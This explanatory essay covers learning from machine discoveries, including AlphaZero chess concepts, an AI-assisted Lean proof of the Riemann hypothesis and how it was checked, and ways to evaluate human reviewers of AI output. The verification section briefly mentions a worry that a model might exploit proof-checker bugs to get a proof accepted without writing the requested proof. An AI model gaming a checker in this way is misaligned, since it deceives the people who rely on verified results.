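People might not have to build knowledge to understand it if they could learn it from machines. One attempt at this used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. AlphaZero is arguably a hybrid system because it combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but nobody can directly read what it has learned about chess.

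Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts inside the network. For any position, part of the network produces a list of numbers, z. The researchers took a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and one that it considered worse, and searched for another list of numbers, v, such that:

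v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ come from the preferred and the worse sequence at step t, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Among the lists that satisfied the condition, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. They treated this list as a concept that might explain AlphaZero's preference.

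They then looked for concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it got better at similar ones. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

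Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four of the remaining concepts, which nobody described to them in words. They first chose moves in four positions per concept. Next, they saw AlphaZero's moves for the same positions, with the continuations it predicted. Finally, they tried new positions for the same concepts.

In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's moves for this concept beforehand but found two out of four afterwards.

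All four grandmasters improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Together, they matched AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions (25 per cent) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) after it. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes one case in which a grandmaster failed to apply a concept from AlphaZero consistently. The concept involved gaining space on the board, even if that meant giving up a pawn. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first positions but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could try to hold on to the extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suspect that people give more weight to some familiar principles than AlphaZero does.

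This is encouraging, but it doesn't yet meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, because no comparison group studied the same positions without AlphaZero's answers. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that seeing several surprising moves may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for more, and that some positions may have been harder than others.

The lesson was also more like the apprenticeships Michie described than a textbook. The researchers found the concepts hard to put into words. A grandmaster can use such knowledge to play better chess, but a reviewer who had learned a medical rule this way could not easily tell a colleague what was wrong with the rule.

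King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that this kind of teaching, called ultra-strong learning, should be "a central objective" for machines that do research, so that people don't have to accept the machines' discoveries on authority. King built Adam, a robot that represented competing hypotheses about yeast in logic and ran experiments to choose between them.

King's practical test is whether scientists taught by the machine can then predict results, design experiments or solve problems that they could not before. The machine might need to present the same discovery as an equation, a causal account and a set of examples, and to adapt its teaching to what each person already knows. The explanation must also reflect the evidence and reasoning behind the discovery, because an LLM can produce a persuasive story that has little to do with either.

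King lists improving human understanding as one of nine criteria for judging whether an AI scientist has done work worthy of a Nobel Prize, but doesn't make teaching an absolute requirement. Strong evidence of improved understanding would be a controlled study of human performance, which is a much better standard than asking people whether an explanation makes sense. However, to show that machines can meet this standard, King cites the experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, whose four short rules were far simpler than most scientific discoveries.

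Teaching also takes the learner's time. Schut and colleagues limited each grandmaster to three or four concepts because the positions took so long to analyse. At that pace, people would learn only a small part of what a productive AI scientist discovered, however well it taught.

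## What has happened to understanding in mathematics as machines write the proofs?

Mathematicians now face King's problem on a large scale. Language models write proofs, programs such as Lean verify them, and results arrive faster than people can learn from them. The most famous of these results is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved in November 2026 with the company's model, Claude. Other mathematicians confirmed within a day that the proof was correct, but two weeks later they were still working out why it works.

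### What Alpöge did, and what Claude did

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. It matters because the zeros determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their expected distribution. Roughly speaking, each zero adds a wave to this deviation. If the zero has real part β, the height of the wave grows in proportion to X^β, where X is how far one has counted. At X = 10¹², X^β is a million if β is ½ and a billion if β is ¾.

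The zeros lie symmetrically around ½, so it is enough to rule out zeros with real part greater than ½. A strong upper bound on a suitable sum over the primes can do this, because any such zero would eventually push the sum past the bound. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the proof's main inequality as a bound of this type.

Claude had tried the problem before and failed. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the attempt still raised the minimum proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent.

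By Alpöge's account, the successful argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. The method shows that a set of points is small. One builds a polynomial that is not zero everywhere but vanishes m times at each point in the set. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so:

number of points ≤ D ÷ m

With D = 1,000 and m = 10, there can be at most 100 points. The method depends on making the polynomial vanish repeatedly, which you detect by differentiating it, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

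Alpöge had studied the tools around the problem since his student days. He chose to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a toy version of the problem, and guided Claude to a setting that resembled the toy version. Their work led them to theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. A chain of these could imitate the repeated zeros. Claude proposed a chain of about √X links for a sum over numbers up to X, or 1,000 links if X is a million. Alpöge recalls being as surprised by dozens of Claude's other suggestions.

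*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's summary that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge also admits to having little mastery of one area the proof relies on, and to announcing a complete argument before learning much of the surrounding mathematics. So the person who knew most about how the proof came about could not explain all of it. The account is one participant's recollection, written within days by an employee of the company that makes Claude, but the admission goes against his interest, which makes it easier to believe.

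Alpöge released only the Lean version, some 17 million lines of code. Someone reading a line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 23 years to finish it. He joked that a version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later put the real figure at about 60,000 pages and thought most of the material was probably unnecessary.

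### Who checked what

Nobody had to read the 17 million lines to establish that they were correct. Someone did have to read the statement they prove. Lightly simplified, it is:

```
for every complex number s:
  if riemannZeta s = 0
  and s is not −2, −4, −6, ...
  and s ≠ 1
  then the real part of s is 1/2
```

The third condition excludes 1, where Mathlib gives the zeta function an arbitrary value. Mathlib already contained this definition, and specialists in number theory and Lean had vetted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had changed the definition of the zeta function.

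The rest of the work was mechanical. Volunteers compiled the code and extracted the raw proof into a plain data file, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere with the checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on 21 November, the day after the release.

| Question | Who or what answered it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
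| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Specialists who had read the definition | Yes |
| Does the code prove exactly that statement? | Two independent comparison programs | Yes |
| Does it assume anything extra? | A program that lists the axioms used | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Does every step follow? | Lean's own checker and several independent ones | Yes |
| Why is the theorem true? | People studying the argument | Unfinished |

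Using several proof checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that this became more urgent in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding such bugs. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof, although Breitner had never seen one do so without instructions. Breitner's checker, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. It checked the whole Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

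Sutherland, at MIT, and Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, both used Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming work, to run their checks. Claude had also helped write the proof, but conventional programs produced the results of the checks. The apparent circularity is therefore less worrying than in OntoAgent, where Claude itself judged the entries it had written. Sutherland published the proof files and Rubinstein the scripts, so anyone can repeat the runs, and dozens of people reported compiling the code successfully.

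### What people have learned from it

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original's length. When Rubinstein checked this proof too, all six checkers accepted it and the statements matched. The run at Waterloo lacked one security precaution, a sealed environment for the comparison program, but Sutherland's runs included it and gave the same result.

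The same group also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines. It is roughly four times as long as the compact one, presumably because spelling out more of the steps makes code easier to follow. A mathematician reading ten seconds a line could finish the compact edition in about five weeks, but few would understand it at that speed.

Rubinstein is also writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. A first draft of 164 pages appeared on 21 November and a second, of 265 pages, the next day. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality and two further estimates. It then reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses, stated in classical terms but not proved there, and works through the simplest case in full. These gaps are the parts that somebody still has to translate from Lean into an argument a number theorist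 would recognise, and they don't cast doubt on the theorem.

Mathematicians therefore already know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that this also establishes hundreds of results that had been proved only by assuming the hypothesis. Mathematicians also have an outline of the argument and a list of the published results it uses.

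Most mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true and hoped that a proof would bring new ideas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams reported on 24 November that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas that would help elsewhere. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has promoted Lean for years, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

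MYCIN's users also lacked reasons, but only because the rules left them out. A Lean proof omits nothing, but the reasons are somewhere among almost 1.5 million linked definitions and results, and the few that matter are hard to find. This is more hopeful, because people can keep working on the file with machines' help. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

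Few machine-written proofs will get this much attention. OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical results at once in October. One person with a computer can now verify more mathematics than a university department could understand in years. McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs in the release and checked them for consistency, adding "not that I understood any of them".

The Riemann proof is a poor experiment on what happens to understanding when a machine does the work, because nobody tested what number theorists understood before and after, and no second group received a human proof of the same theorem. The closest thing to a comparison is a draft of about 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who claims to have proved the hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is right, they will be able to ask which proof they learned more from, but the two differ in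 length, style and method as well as in who wrote them, and many readers will have studied both. Important human proofs can also take years to digest, so slow progress in the first two weeks doesn't show that machine proofs are harder to learn from.

### Problems as a proxy for understanding

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration against the way AI companies were using mathematics. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier. Tao, who signed the declaration, introduces it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) and regrets that the urgency left no time to consult more widely.

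The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object to companies measuring progress by the number of problems solved. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report from 第一财经, sets out their argument that mathematicians value a famous problem mainly as a landmark. Solving one used to require a new insight, method or concept, so a solution was good evidence that somebody had understood something new. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the work until it could enter a textbook, which sometimes took decades or longer.

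If a machine can solve the problem without anyone gaining that understanding, the evidence loses its value. A company that optimises for solved problems may then produce many true-or-false verdicts but few ideas people can use. The declaration adds that rushed announcements leave no time to extract the new ideas or credit the earlier work they build on. Mathematicians would still need to develop even a correct and original idea from a machine and connect it to the rest of the subject.

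The signatories also worry about students. Teachers set problems to develop the abilities that research requires, and a student who gets the answer from a machine may not develop them. The trial in which programmers with an assistant learned less about a new library gives this some support, although it did not involve mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh fears professional mathematicians could also lose direct experience of understanding.

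More than 7,000 people had signed within about a week. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had not, and explained why in a post. In a reply published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections would not age well. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, as geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation and later to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, already took decades and thousands of pages, too much for any one person to absorb fully. A machine's proof may likewise need a whole community to interpret it, and Nguyen doesn't think this is necessarily a fault.

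Nguyen is right that mathematicians have never required one person to understand everything. But the classification is a weaker precedent than it looks, because each part of the human proof had an author who understood it and could answer questions. Alpöge could not do this for all of the Riemann proof, and some machine proofs may have no human author who can answer questions about any part. Nguyen's comparison will hold if communities manage to interpret such proofs. The shorter Lean version and Rubinstein's guide, both written with AI, are early signs that they might.

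Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than the medallists in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from, so AI has not really proved the Riemann hypothesis. They observe that human proofs are often incomplete, contain small mistakes and rely on readers' background knowledge to fill the gaps. Some gaps are serious, as in the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians announced it as finished in the early 1980s, but the quasithin case remained incomplete until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004.

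Still, De Toffoli and Duede's definition has the awkward consequence that the Lean file would become a proof once someone explained it well enough, without any line of it changing. The hypothesis is true whether or not they call the file a proof, and other mathematicians can rely on it now. They are objecting to the lack of an explanation, and it would be clearer to say so.

Some mathematicians want to reward explanations directly. According to McBurnett, Tao argued in a public lecture last summer that mathematicians should put less weight on being first to prove a result and more on digesting proofs. Digesting a proof includes explaining it, refereeing it, and eventually finding what Tao calls the result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, similarly suggests in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that new and compelling "motivated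 explanations" should earn the academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned in the past.

This would replace one proxy for understanding with another, and explanations are harder to judge than proofs. No program can certify that an explanation is good. Readers may also find an explanation satisfying without learning much from it, as in the experiments where people's opinions of explanations poorly predicted their performance. If explanations bring jobs and prizes, people will presumably ask AI to write them too. Readers could still learn from them, but the published work would again not show what its author understands. To find that out, someone would have to ask the author about a case the paper doesn't cover, such as what happens if one assumption is dropped.

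## How are human-in-the-loop designs evaluated, and what do the evaluations show?

A question about an unfamiliar case can show what one author understands. A company that puts a reviewer between a language model and a rule set needs to know more, because a reviewer who understands every rule may still work slowly or throw out good entries. Researchers can measure at least seven things, and any one of them can mislead on its own:

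| Measure | How to get it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's accuracy | Score its outputs before anyone reviews them | Whether people can use or correct them |
| Person's accuracy | Have people do the task without the machine | Whether the machine would help |
| Joint accuracy | Have people do the task with the machine | Whether either would do better alone |
| Time and effort | Record everyone's hours, including preparation | The quality of the result |
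| Errors caught | Count the wrong outputs that the person stops | The good outputs that they also stop |
| Right outputs rejected | Count the good outputs that the person stops | The errors that they let through |
| Comprehension afterwards | Test people on new cases without help | Whether the work itself was any good |

Evaluations can easily undercount the human effort that a hybrid system requires. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar et al., 2026) reviews 21 hybrid systems, one of which used cancer-staging rules that had taken experts 18 months to encode. A study that timed only the doctors using that system would leave out those 18 months.

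### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Suppose a person gets 80 per cent of cases right alone, a machine gets 88 per cent right alone, and the two together get 86 per cent. The machine has helped the person by 6 points, but a company that cared only about accuracy would do better to leave the person out. Complementarity, the gain over the better of the two alone, is negative:

complementarity = joint accuracy − better accuracy alone = 86 − 88 = −2 points

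The loss comes from cases where the two disagree. With 100 cases, the numbers might be:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

Assume the pair keeps the 70 answers that the person and the machine both got right. If the person sided with the machine in all 28 disagreements, the pair would get 70 + 18 = 88 right. If the person chose correctly every time, the pair would get 98. A pair that gets 86 right has chosen correctly in only 16 of the 28 disagreements. The person therefore adds accuracy only by settling disagreements better than they would by always siding with the machine, and this gets harder as the machine improves.

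### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They accepted only experiments that reported all three scores: people alone, AI alone and both together. To compare such different tasks, they converted each difference into a common unit, Hedges' g:

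g ≈ (mean of the pair − mean of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better party alone (g = −0.23), a loss of 2.3 points on a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Pairs did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). The typical experiment therefore resembled the example with 80, 88 and 86 per cent.

The average conceals large differences:

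| Pair compared with the better party alone | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks, with open-ended answers | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People stronger than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was significant (p = 0.006). That difference is discouraging for plans to turn people into validators, because writing a rule is a creation task, while approving or rejecting a machine's draft is a decision task.

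Whether the human or the AI was stronger alone mattered even more. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, using an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI alone, so complementarity was −4 points. People classifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, a complementarity of +9 points.

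Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A simpler explanation may account for part of the pattern. The person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems, so the better the AI was, the more the person could lose by overruling it.

Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference. This result challenges the common claim that hybrid systems' explanations are an advantage, but the analysis grouped all kinds of explanation together, so it provides little evidence about readable rules in particular. The average is also a poor guide to any single system, because 97.7 per cent of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error.

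The same researchers have since automated the work in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI, read the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

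The second figure comes from only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten comparisons included the AI's own score. Without that score, a comparison can show that AI helps people, but not that people improve on the AI's performance. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap and the experiments differed, so this doesn't show that human-AI pairs are getting worse.

Two of the newer findings are more hopeful. Human-AI pairs did better by both standards when they divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks (p = 0.005 compared with people alone, p = 0.031 compared with the better party). AI also helped people more when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002), unlike in the earlier analysis. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work or offer explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The researchers audited only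 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected errors.

Medicine shows a similar pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and others' meta-analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. They did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

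Companies may still have good reasons to keep people involved where a machine scores higher. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, in which case the useful comparison is between the human-AI combination and people alone. A person may also be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very expensive errors, even if they lower average performance.

### A hybrid system that beat both parties

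The tool for screening cancer patients for clinical trials is one of the few hybrid systems tested in a randomised comparison of people working with and without the AI. Massive Bio's *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*, an early account of the test, reports that two research coordinators reviewed 356 patients' charts and were right 71.5 per cent of the time alone and 76.1 per cent with the AI (p < 0.001).

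The trial also scored the AI alone. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that coordinators with the AI were more accurate than either the AI or coordinators alone, so complementarity was positive overall. But Parikh, who led the trial, writes in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that the pair did worse than the AI alone where the AI was right and the staff were sceptical, and attributes this to confirmation bias.

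This is good evidence that a hybrid system and a person can do better together, but weaker evidence about people in general, because the two coordinators may not be typical. They also worked from old records, so the study could not show whether more patients would have joined a clinical trial.

### Who is assisting whom?

The screening trial scored the coordinators' work as well as the software's. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that researchers often neglect the human part because they misunderstand who is in charge. In a system that recommends videos, the AI decides what to show, and people only correct it or give it feedback. Natarajan and colleagues accept the name "human in the loop" for this kind of system.

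Natarajan and colleagues' contrasting example is a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain. The AI points out the diabetes and suggests reconsidering. The physician may reply that relieving acute pain matters more, or may change the prescription. The physician is in charge and would treat patients with or without the software. Natarajan and colleagues call this "AI in the loop" and think many systems labeled "human in the loop" belong in this group.

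If the AI decides, its accuracy is a reasonable measure of the whole system, but if the physician decides, accurate warnings may change nothing because the physician already knew about the patient's diabetes or ignores the software. The evaluation then has to establish whether prescriptions, and ultimately patients' health, improve when the physician has the AI. Natarajan and colleagues consider ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see what difference it makes, essential for such systems.

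*Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* tested a hybrid system on the management of acute gallbladder inflammation. The system scored 96.7 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for general surgeons, 78.7 for gastroenterologists and 71.0 for emergency physicians. These figures don't show how well a surgeon would do with the system's advice. The test also measured agreement with guidelines, which gave the system an advantage because its knowledge base was guidelines for this condition. That advantage might matter less with a real patient.

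The argument about evaluation is convincing, although the paper presents no new data and its two categories are hard to keep apart. It classes fraud detection as automation, even though a person confirms the transactions that the AI flags. It also accepts that the categories are nested, since checking whether two drugs interact may suit automation while the diagnosis that includes this check needs a physician in charge. Formal authority doesn't settle which category applies either, because a physician who accepts every suggestion is formally in charge while the AI effectively makes the decisions.

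### Planting errors to test the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. To measure it, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong. In the study of Color Health's cancer system, an error that the reviewing physician overlooked counted as a success. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting known errors among the outputs.

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 entries for a knowledge base, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of these and also rejects 19 good entries:

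| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Right entries | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| All entries | 951 | 49 | 1,000 |

The reviewer caught 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejected 2 per cent of the good entries. This reduced the share of wrong entries from 5 per cent to 20 of the 951 accepted entries, or about 2.1 per cent. The reviewer's overall accuracy was (30 + 931) ÷ 1,000 = 96.1 per cent, only 1.1 percentage points higher than if they had accepted everything unread.

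Whether the review was worth the effort depends on the price of an error. At 30 seconds per entry, it takes about 8 hours and 20 minutes, which costs $333 if the reviewer earns $40 an hour. Suppose it costs $10 to replace a good entry that the reviewer rejected. If each wrong entry would do $100 of damage, then:

net benefit = 30 × $100 − 19 × $10 − $333 = $2,477

If each error did only $10 of damage, the same review would lose $223. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include time, money and the damage from different errors, because a single accuracy score does not reflect these differences.

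The 20 missed errors don't prove automation bias, since some may be hard for anyone to see. A second group could write their own entries from the same source passages before seeing the machine's. If they got 45 of the 50 difficult passages right, while people who saw the machine's entry first corrected only 30, the machine's suggestions probably caused the difference of 15. Researchers should also look for the opposite mistake, distrusting a correct AI, which Parikh's team found among the coordinators.

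Planted errors have limits as a test of reviewers. Catching 30 out of 50 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 46 to 72 per cent, before allowing for differences between reviewers. The errors also have to resemble real ones, so a parental-leave rule that says "more than" instead of "at least" is a better test than one with an obvious typing mistake. Reviewers who expect one error in 20 may search harder than those who expect one in 1,000. If the entries are meant for real use, someone must remove the planted errors that the reviewer missed.

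### When no real user takes the test

A program with the right answers would have caught all 50 errors and rejected nothing. Many experiments on correcting concepts used such a program in place of a person. Scaraggi and colleagues note that researchers in active learning, where a system chooses examples for people to label, also often assume that those people never make mistakes. These simulations can show how much a perfect reviewer could achieve, which helps rule out designs that would fail even then, but they can't show how much a real reviewer will achieve.

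Evaluations can also use artificial cases. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a system that combines an LLM with a rule engine to screen patients for early cancer trials. If a patient's eligibility is unclear, the system emails the doctor in charge of the trial and uses the reply to reassess it. Its developers tested it on synthetic patients. Such a test can show that the software sends the right questions and processes the answers, but in practice a busy doctor might reply late, misread the question or not reply at all.

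Simulation can be a sensible stage in a larger project. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) describes a system that learns rules for classifying text from labelled examples. The researchers ran a simulation with stored labels and a study with 18 people. Each person used three versions of the system, in varying order so that practice would not always favour the same version.

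Expert ratings often don't measure whether people would catch a system's errors. All 21 studies that Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed reported some human evaluation, but some used panels of only three to five raters. In a test on 20 eye cases, clinicians rated one system 4.8 out of 5 for how easily they could trace its reasoning. This shows that they liked what they saw, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a faulty step.

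Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness. In the experiments on learned rules, people's opinions of an explanation poorly predicted how well they could use it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found studies that only asked people whether they thought a method was explainable, yes or no. Others asked people to choose between the researchers' explanation and an obviously bad one, such as one with grammatical errors. The paper also cites evidence that experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand a method they helped design. Asking a language model to judge the explanations is no more reliable, since high marks from LLM judges did not lead to better learning in the circuit trial.

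### How often do researchers test people?

Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Only 253 mentioned human testing or feedback in the title or abstract, and only 128 of these, 0.7 per cent of the total, had tested their method with people. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part.

The true share is probably higher, because the search included phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user test" but not the common phrase "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7 per cent. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which Nauta and others found that one in five evaluated their method with users. That figure is probably a better guide, because it doesn't depend on the wording of an abstract, but it still means that most papers did not test their method with users.

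Some researchers skipped human tests because they considered their method explainable by design. Researchers on hybrid systems may be especially tempted to do this. Marra and colleagues write that neurosymbolic models can typically be considered interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic components. But people differ in how much complexity they can follow, so researchers still have to test whether readers understand the reasoning.

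There seems to be no similar count for neurosymbolic papers as a whole, but partial surveys have found few systems that involve people. Zhang's team found only three human-in-the-loop systems among 84 papers on explainable knowledge engineering. Scaraggi and colleagues found few neurosymbolic systems designed for collaboration and describe five. One of these, a planner for household tasks, did better with a language model, a knowledge graph and a person than with the model alone. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the person, or how well the person would have done alone. Scaraggi and colleagues also propose a general framework for such systems and call for standard validation procedures. They illustrate the framework with driving and security alerts but have not tested it on people.

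Medical researchers probably consult people more often, but the quality of their evaluations is hard to judge. Gorenshtein and colleagues write that all 21 studies they reviewed had a high risk of bias, but their table gives only six that rating. They recommend that future studies follow systems in use and measure whether they prevent errors, save time and help clinicians trust the output to the right degree.

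### What European law requires of overseers

The lack of human testing may soon have legal consequences. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

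- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hybrid systems have no special status under these rules. The rules apply to a hybrid system that a company uses to select job applicants, but generally not to an airline's chatbot for refund questions.

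The requirements for listed uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover is 2 August 2028.

Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but not how well they must do it. A company could prove that its reviewers catch 60 per cent of planted errors and still not know whether that is enough. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained exactly how companies should comply or how anyone will enforce the rules, which is a little harsh given Article 14's list.

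Most current evaluations could not show whether people can oversee a system effectively. A high accuracy score for the machine doesn't show that anyone would notice when it fails, and a favourable survey doesn't show that users interpret the output correctly. Planted errors would help to show whether overseers notice faults and resist automation bias, and a comprehension test would show whether they can interpret the output. Neither would show whether overseers have real authority. A reviewer whose manager counts approvals per hour, for example, may have little practical freedom to object. To assess authority, an inspector would need records of how often people overrode the system and what happened afterwards.

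### A study that could answer the question

Suppose a hospital group wants an LLM to draft rules from medical guidelines and its physicians to review them. A sound study would compare four ways of working, with the same guidelines in each:

| Way of working | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Physicians write the rules themselves | How well people do alone |
| The machine's rules go into use unreviewed | How well the machine does alone |
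| Physicians review the rules without links to the guidelines | How much a basic review adds |
| Physicians review the rules with links to the guidelines | How much the links add |

The researchers would put the unreviewed rules into a test system rather than a hospital ward. They would recruit physicians who would do the job in practice and randomly assign them to the three groups that need people. They would publish their planned analyses beforehand. Independent specialists would decide which rules were correct without knowing who or what had written them, and rate how much harm each error could do.

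The draft rules would include planted errors of kinds that automatic checks miss, such as a lost exception or a rule that is consistent but false. The researchers would count the errors each physician caught, the good rules each physician rejected, and the total hours spent on preparation, review and repair. They would also have to check whether anyone had secretly used another AI. McClune cites a report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

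Such a study has to be fairly large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 86 and 88 per cent accuracy, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about 4,400 independent judgements in each group. Thirty physicians who each judged 150 rules would supply 4,500, but judgements by the same physician are not independent, so more would be needed. A smaller study could still detect large effects, but researchers should report the smallest effect it could reliably detect.

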